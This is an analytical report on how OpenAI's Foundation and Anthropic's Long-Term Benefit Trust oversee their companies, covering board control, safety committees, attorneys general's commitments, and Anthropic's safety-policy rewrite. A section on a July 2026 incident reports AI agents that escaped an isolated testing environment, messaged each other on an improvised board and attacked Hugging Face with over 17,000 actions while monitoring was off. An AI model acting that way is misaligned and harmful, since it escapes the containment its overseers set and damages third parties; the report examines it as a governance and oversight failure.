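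Like Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing. Staff of the FTC, the US competition regulator, found that such partnerships had given cloud companies some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. Because Anthropic has two such partners, it is less exposed to a threat from either than OpenAI was when it depended on Microsoft alone. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic also carry almost no votes.

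## The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI since 2025

When OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and stopped managing the business directly. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with its own board. The Foundation's control now depends on a special class of shares and on written commitments that two state attorneys general can enforce, whereas Musk had nothing comparable in writing when he sued over OpenAI's founding promises.

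### The bargain with the attorneys general

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit ran charitable projects and kept only a minority shareholder's powers, as *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. The statement is by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and AI policy campaigners who criticised the restructuring.

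Two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. Jennings reviewed the plans for more than a year and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two officials had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure SoftBank's money, and a lawsuit could have delayed it. They agreed not to object in return for 20 commitments, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and in a similar statement that Jennings issued (together, the "restructuring agreements").

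### The shares that choose the board

At closing, the Foundation held about 26% of the company's equity, worth roughly $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's stake. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its percentage has probably fallen since. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

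The Foundation's control comes from its OpenAI Class N shares, not from this stake. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. This would still be true if the stake fell to 5%. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
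- issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, other shares that vote for directors
- change its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The Foundation can remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share counts equally, the Foundation's 26% could not block a removal, because the remaining 74% is more than two-thirds. But Microsoft held about 27% at closing and everyone else held 47%, so investors who wanted to remove a director for putting safety ahead of profit would have needed Microsoft's support. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacement. This is a slow way to take over a board, but the possibility might make an individual director more cautious.

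### The safety rule and the committee

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC's board. But on safety and security, the certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director who votes to hold back a profitable model on safety grounds therefore doesn't have to justify the decision to shareholders in financial terms.

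The rule leaves directors to decide what the mission requires. Fortune (2026) traced changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's filings and quoted the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who was concerned that neither entity's mission now explicitly mentions safety. He thought this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. Under the rule, a director could sincerely argue that releasing a useful model early benefits humanity.

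The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most specific power over safety. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024. At first, it included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its current authority dates from a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published.

The restructuring agreements keep the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within the Foundation. The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions in this area. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model's risks are below the thresholds in OpenAI's own policies.

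The SSC's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He also receives the information that its directors regularly receive, and anything further they receive about safety. His right to information covers only what the directors receive, so if managers don't tell them about a failed test, he isn't entitled to hear about it, although the SSC could still ask.

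### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

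The notice gives Bonta time to act, but he can't veto a change. To stop one, he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The memorandum requires advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority but doesn't specify how far in advance.

It also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares. The notice clause doesn't mention this step, though it would probably count as a change of control. The directors would also have to reconcile it with their fiduciary duty to the mission. Neither party can terminate the memorandum without the other's written consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any disputes.

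Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. In theory, he could challenge the restructuring itself if OpenAI had misled him. But OpenAI has little reason to fear this, because undoing the restructuring would be very disruptive now that investors have put in another $122 billion. The attorneys general had the most leverage before the deal closed. Since then, a lawsuit over a particular failure has been the more credible threat.

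### What the committee has done

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more data before its final review. He recalled no pushback when it used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's power works in practice. Requesting more data is also a mild step that overseers can take often, unlike dismissing a chief executive. But in his published remarks, Kolter doesn't identify the models, the length of the delays or the committee's concerns, and some of these events may have happened before the restructuring.

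The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the SSC's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily tolerate. A better test would be a refusal that blocked a major OpenAI launch while a rival was about to release a similar model, but no such refusal is publicly known.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The important questions for the Foundation's control are who at OpenAI had seen the warning signs and whether they told the SSC. Not For Private Gain assembled a chronology from press coverage, Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's own accounts.

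| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | Supposedly separate agents begin exchanging messages on an improvised internal message board by 12 May. A team notices, but OpenAI doesn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
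| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| The following weekend | Agents carry out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to OpenAI's tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

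OpenAI's staff therefore had several opportunities to stop the tests, in May, in late June and after the crash on 4 July. Responders and research teams made the known decisions. Public accounts don't establish how much senior executives knew before the attack, or whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

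The power to halt a release did not help here because the harm happened during testing. The SSC's wider authority over how OpenAI develops models does seem to cover such tests, but the committee could use it only if it knew about the problem. If managers never told the committee, the failure was mainly in reporting, and more formal power would not have helped. But if the committee knew in June and let the tests continue, it exercised poor judgment. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing what it told the SSC and when.

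### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's replies

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed each of the 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, often because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to provide the Foundation with staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

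The coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. The SSC's members are part-time directors, so without staff they must rely heavily on the people they oversee.

OpenAI Group must provide whatever staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC lacks staff, it's probably because the Foundation hasn't insisted on them.

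Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue. The SSC's approval right and the mission-only rule both depend on that definition. The coalition asks, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It had earlier criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. The contract relevant to these rules may define "safety and security", but it isn't public. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, doesn't clarify the term either. It dates from April 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it to include the SSC's power to stop a release.

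OpenAI has mostly explained its position in statements about other matters. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* stresses that the Foundation controls the company and that both have the same mission. The OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", and credits the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the structure. After the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI spokesperson promised a thorough review with outside advisers and a technical report for the authorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. These statements answer the charge that the Foundation has no formal control, but not the questions about staff and scope.

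Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as an overseer. That may read too much into the remark, since Taylor had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. But the interpretation fits the Foundation's hiring, which had concentrated on grants.

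### Why overlapping boards make a weak check

When Not For Private Gain published its assessment, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's strongest right is to remove the company's directors. If the whole company board had supported a decision, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove colleagues for something they had approved themselves. The overlap also weakens the Foundation's approval rights, because if the nine shared directors agree to a sale on the company's board, they are unlikely to refuse consent on the Foundation's.

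The overlap probably improves detection, because the Foundation's directors know everything that OpenAI Group's board knows, but it greatly reduces the chance that they will act on what they know. If *d* in the earlier condition is 1, so that they notice every breach, but *c* is 0.05, a penalty of 100 produces an expected loss of only 5.

There is a reasonable case for sharing directors between the two boards. The outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 struggled partly because they knew too little about the company, and a completely separate board could have the same problem. On safety and security, both boards must consider only the mission, so in principle a person can serve on both without divided loyalties.

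That argument doesn't apply to other matters, where OpenAI Group's directors must also consider shareholders' profits. The conflict is clearest when the Foundation and the other shareholders compete for the same money. For example, according to press reports in July 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all its owners would bear the cost, and a Foundation with 22.3% would lose about $9.5 billion. If the shares came entirely from the Foundation, it would bear the full $43 billion loss. OpenAI had not said which it intended. Mostly the same directors would represent both sides in negotiating how to split the cost.

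Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment that campaigners published a year after the restructuring, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. These ties don't prove that anyone voted improperly, but OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members count as independent, and directors with such ties take part in that decision.

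The agreements provide for annual training on directors' duties, which is meant to manage the conflict. Outside lawyers give the training together with OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, who works for the company the Foundation is supposed to control.

### A second director outside the company's board

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI one year to ensure that a second Foundation director, in addition to the SSC's chair, did not serve on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but both also joined OpenAI Group's board. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation met the requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI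 Group's board.

Christiano is an unusual choice for a company about to sell its shares to the public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stresses that these are rough personal estimates. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also says that joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and asks outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

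His expertise should make it harder for managers to give the SSC an incomplete picture without anyone noticing. He may also have some influence beyond his vote, since a public resignation by someone with his reputation would alarm staff and regulators. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. If all 11 vote, a majority is six, so Christiano and Kolter need four of those nine to vote with them before the Foundation can dismiss anyone.

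The first annual report on the mission was also due around the anniversary of the restructuring, although the memorandum requires a report at least once a year without setting a date. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by mid-November 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover the SSC's staff, how the committee used its powers and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack.

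### The attorneys general respond

Officials who were not party to the restructuring agreements were among the first to respond to the attack. On 4 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about it. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes a coalition of 15 states, and Alabama separately began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

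Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. On 1 October he served a subpoena, asking about cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face case, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and that he counted 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had worked extensively to understand and address the problem. The court has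 not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Both claims rest on general law, so Bonta could have brought them against a company without a nonprofit parent. It is unclear whether the complaint also relies on the restructuring agreements. If it doesn't, the court may never have to decide whether OpenAI's directors followed the mission-only rule or whether the SSC did its job.

Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state wants better monitoring, secure testing environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $200,000 for 80 incidents, or $42.5 million if the court counted each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face. Even the larger sum is less than half a percent of OpenAI's reported revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A court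 order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company far more than the fine.

### What a stock listing would change

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI aims to go public in 2027 and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links the appointments of Vélez and Vince to the plan to go public.

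A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's rights. The Foundation would still appoint the board through its Class N shares, and OpenAI Group could not weaken the rights attached to those shares without getting the Foundation's approval and notifying the attorneys general. The SSC's approval right is less certain because it rests partly on an unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both sets of rights will survive.

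Because the Foundation chooses every director, OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company under stock-exchange rules, which exempt such companies from needing a majority of independent directors and independent nominating and compensation committees. But the restructuring agreements require all of these, so OpenAI could not use the exemptions without breaking them.

A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over the balancing duty. At a valuation of $852 billion, it would cut the minimum holding needed to sue from about $17 billion in shares to $2 million, which a charity or a wealthy individual concerned about safety could afford. But no court has decided whether such a suit could also enforce OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety matters.

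New shares issued in a listing would reduce the Foundation's percentage again and weaken its ability to resist a two-thirds vote to remove a director. The larger risk is that investors will ask for weaker Class N rights as a condition of buying. OpenAI's losses give them some leverage, and the Foundation's wealth depends on the share price. If they did ask, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to refuse, and nine of its 11 members also have duties to OpenAI, which would be seeking the investment.

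## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, separated the job of appointing directors from the job of being one. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors, and in early 2026 none of those directors was also a trustee. At OpenAI, most of the people who appoint directors are directors themselves.

In 2023, Anthropic gave an economic reason for the Trust. Directors have strong incentives to serve the shareholders who elect them. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for themselves, but the general public can't, and Anthropic thought AI might do the public unusually great harm. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already allowed its directors to weigh that harm, but nobody could hold them to account if they didn't. The trustees were meant to provide that accountability in rare, high-stakes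 matters, such as whether management tests future models carefully for catastrophic risks, and to stay out of everyday business.

### The original design

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into their 2021 investment documents and replaced it with the Trust in 2023. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees may not have a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explain that the short terms make trustees re-evaluate one another often.

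The Trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which gave it the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The right to elect the third was due in May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. The company had wanted a gradual start so that it could correct mistakes in what it called an experiment.

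Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the Trust to fill. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found a rule in the certificate of incorporation that prevents the company from diluting the Trust's majority by adding directors. Any change in the board's size needs the Trust's consent, unless the Trust elects at least half of the added directors. If the Trust starts with three of five seats and fills one of every two new ones, it will have four of seven, then five of nine, and will never lose its majority.

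The trustees have no direct authority over executives. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. But the Trust can replace the directors it elected at any time, with or without cause, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought that something like Altman's dismissal could happen at Anthropic too.

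Even if the Trust's directors hold a majority and vote together, they might not be able to act alone. According to Fried and Reiter, some board decisions may need the vote of either a particular investor-elected director or at least 61% of all directors. Three of five directors is 60% and four of seven is 57%, so the Trust's directors would fall short either way. These decisions are listed in an unpublished agreement with investors. If they include dismissing the chief executive, the Trust's four directors would need one more vote.

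The Trust is also entitled to five days' advance notice of some major transactions, much less than OpenAI must give California's attorney general.

### What it takes to change the Trust's powers

Anthropic said in 2023 that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but gave no figures. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes two ways of reaching the required shareholder vote, both of which exclude the Trust's own shares.

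| Method | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups, all of which must agree | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock (from the first main funding round) and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

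These were the terms before the stock-market listing of November 2026, when the founders' company, Founder LLC, had a control share of its own.

Founders who together hold more than a quarter of the founders' stock can now block a change under the first method, and any group with more than 15% of the votes can block one under the second. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven co-founders owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic in February 2026, or about 13% in total. Some investors' shares carry no votes, so the founders have a larger share of the votes than of the company. If non-voting shares made up 15% of the total, the founders would have had just over 15% of the votes and could have blocked both methods by acting together. Investors can therefore override the trustees, but they may need the founders' help to do it.

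Stein-Perlman found that amending the parts of the certificate that protect the Trust also requires approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two can block an amendment. With four seats, the Trust could do so as long as two of its directors stayed loyal.

Fried and Reiter nevertheless say that shareholders can change the Trust unilaterally, and Morley and colleagues describe a shareholder vote that needs no consent from the trustees. These accounts are compatible if shareholders can take power from the trustees by amending the separate trust agreement, for example by changing who selects them. Anthropic had not published that agreement by May 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether shareholders could bypass the board's approval.

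The company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders have a separate right to enforce the trust agreement. The Trust's designers did not disclose how much stock such a group needs or how long it must have held it. Stein-Perlman first worried that shareholders could use this right to subvert the Trust. He later passed on advice, which he had not verified, that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if trustees break the rules. But the Trust's purpose includes shareholders' financial interests, so shareholders could at least argue that the trustees had neglected those interests. The published accounts do not mention anyone who could enforce the agreement on the public's behalf if the trustees neglected safety.

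### Empty seats

The trustees were slow to use their powers. They were due to elect their first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then only three of the five trustees remained, because Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, had left in April 2024. In June, Stein-Perlman noted that the Trust had not replaced either trustee or filled another vacant seat on Anthropic's board.

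The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board in November 2024, but in 2025 the company's website still listed only four directors. The Trust later added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and in April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority. The trustees have not publicly explained the delay of about 17 months. They may have struggled to find candidates, or seen no urgency because they were satisfied with the company's leaders.

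The Trust-elected majority may also not be fully independent of management. Anthropic's announcement did not specify who had elected each of the seven directors. Fried and Reiter list the four elected by the Trust as Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If they are right, only three of the seven directors are outsiders elected by the Trust, and those three would need another vote to overrule management.

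Almost all the trustees have changed. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had left and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. That left Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, as the only founding trustee. The third trustee was Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, has since joined as the fourth, which leaves one place vacant. According to Anthropic, the trustees are paid for their time but receive no equity or share of profits. They have experience in public health, security, law and economics, but unlike Christiano, none is an AI researcher, so they depend on others to judge safety tests.

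### The 2026 rewrite of the safety policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a general pledge of the kind that the Trust was supposed to protect. The policy, first published in September 2023, linked dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protections. The second version, from October 2024, had maintained the pledge "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

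Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic replaced many of its other commitments with public goals, and it grades its own progress toward them.

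Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three main reasons. Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so reaching one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards that future models would need might also be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the strongest protection against model-weight theft was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

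The Trust's formal role in the change was limited to advising the board, and the trustees had no vote. Under the policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board then approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the Trust). The earlier policy had the same rule. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the trustees or their advice.

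The trustees could have had more influence through the board. When the board approved the rewrite, the Trust's appointees did not have a majority, although the Trust had been entitled to one for 15 months. A Trust majority might not have kept the pledge, since the trustees may have found Anthropic's reasons convincing, and the Trust's purpose requires them to balance safety against other interests. But because they had been slow to fill seats, they could not have stopped the change through the directors they appointed, even if they had opposed it.

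The same rewrite gave the Trust a right to approve some of the Risk Reports that Anthropic must now publish regularly on its models. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and then share it with the board and the trustees. But if a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create, the board and the Trust must both approve it. The right could matter because this is the argument that executives are most likely to use under competitive pressure. However, the executives responsible for a report can influence how much it relies on that argument, and the right exists only in the policy, which the board can change after consulting the trustees. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026.

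Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Mint reports that on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published a statement called "MisAnthropic", declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In it, the center accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while retreating from its commitments, and of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The statement's supporters included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and a co-founder of xAI, Igor Babuschkin. Its supporters disagree about whether AI development should slow down or speed up.

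Dario Amodei had answered similar criticism in October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei was given a list of complaints that included the rewrite, and he responded by naming decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill. They included delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agreed that the losses were substantial.

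Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept losses for the sake of safety or principle, but not that anyone could make them do so. The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because the board could always amend the policy. For the pledge to hold when keeping it would hurt the company, someone other than management needed the power to refuse an amendment. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone might hand the lead to less careful companies is serious, but almost any competitor could make it at almost any time.

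### Whether the override makes the Trust powerless

Before he had seen the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless. If shareholders could remove its powers whenever they disliked its actions, trustees might avoid conflict with them, and the shareholders might never need to use that power. He objected most to the secrecy, since nobody could judge the shareholders' power to override the Trust without knowing the voting thresholds and who held the votes. After reading the certificate and looking into Anthropic's shareholders, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an independent person read it and report any serious concerns.

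The designers wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo, but they also thought a new kind of institution would probably contain mistakes. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override the company would be stuck with them if they proved incompetent. Morley and colleagues therefore call the override a failsafe. The threshold for using it rises over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience, and firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

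Fried and Reiter argue for the override, which they call a "kill switch", from the investors' point of view. They expect it to deter trustees from acting unreasonably, which would make a destructive fight less likely. They also doubt that a supermajority of shareholders would use it if humanity were in real danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. But they accept that the override makes it harder for the trustees to achieve their mission.

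That defense works best when everyone can see how large the danger is. In a real dispute, trustees and investors would probably disagree about it, and investors would have a financial stake in the answer. Suppose that releasing a model early would add $40 billion to the value of Anthropic's shares but cause the public an expected $100 billion of harm, of which shareholders would bear $5 billion. Shareholders would gain $35 billion overall, while society as a whole, including shareholders, would lose $60 billion. Anthropic created the Trust because of this gap between private and public costs, yet the override gives shareholders the final say.

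The high threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A few impatient investors can't dismiss the trustees, and founders who side with the trustees against investors can probably protect them. The Trust is therefore most exposed when founders and investors both want something the trustees oppose.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter base much of their case on Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose members would choose their own successors. The board could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

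In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Customers boycotted Unilever's products, several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the two sides went to court. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed the owner and brought about the outcome they were trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors endangered investors' money by firing Altman, who returned anyway. They conclude that guardians whom investors can't remove may do too much as well as too little.

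The Ben & Jerry's case supports a narrow version of this claim by showing that well-meaning guardians can be costly and counterproductive, and that 20 quiet years don't prove an arrangement is stable. It is weaker evidence for the override itself. Unilever was the only shareholder of Ben & Jerry's, so a shareholder override would have let it dismiss the board at will. Anthropic's version requires many founders and investors to agree, a condition the Ben & Jerry's case didn't test.

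The size of the damage is also uncertain, because a large company's share price can fall over several months for many reasons. Fried and Reiter point out that Unilever's separation from its ice-cream business in 2025 ended its exposure to the board, but van den Hoek's *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025) describes the separation as part of a wider growth plan. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

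*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the danger is an unchecked parent company. Unilever got around the independent directors within a year because it controlled operations, so one could equally argue that the directors had too little power. They could make a damaging announcement but, like OpenAI's directors in 2023, could not make their decision last.

OpenAI's investors had no override, but the staff revolt got them the result they wanted. Anthropic's staff and investors would have this kind of leverage even if the certificate included no override. A vote with a high threshold might still be better for everyone than a mass resignation, because it would give the trustees more time to make their case. This is probably the best argument for the override, although it assumes that shareholders and staff would wait for the vote.

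Fried told Gioino that the override makes Anthropic's arrangement workable but that nobody has tested it. Years without a conflict would not settle the argument, because trustees who never opposed the shareholders would never trigger the override. It would be better evidence if the Trust's directors held back a profitable model that founders and investors both wanted to release, and the trustees kept their powers afterwards.

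## Anthropic's founder voting share and the 2026 stock listing

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it gave its founders a control share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, no matter how few ordinary shares they own. The Trust and the founders now each have special control over Anthropic, and the balance of power depends on what each can do without the other.

### A late addition

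Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. It later published seven drafts. Legal 500's *What Anthropic's Seven S-1 Drafts Show* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of them, finds that the first draft had no founder share and left control with the Trust. A later draft added the founder share. The press reported the plan in September, and Anthropic filed publicly in late October.

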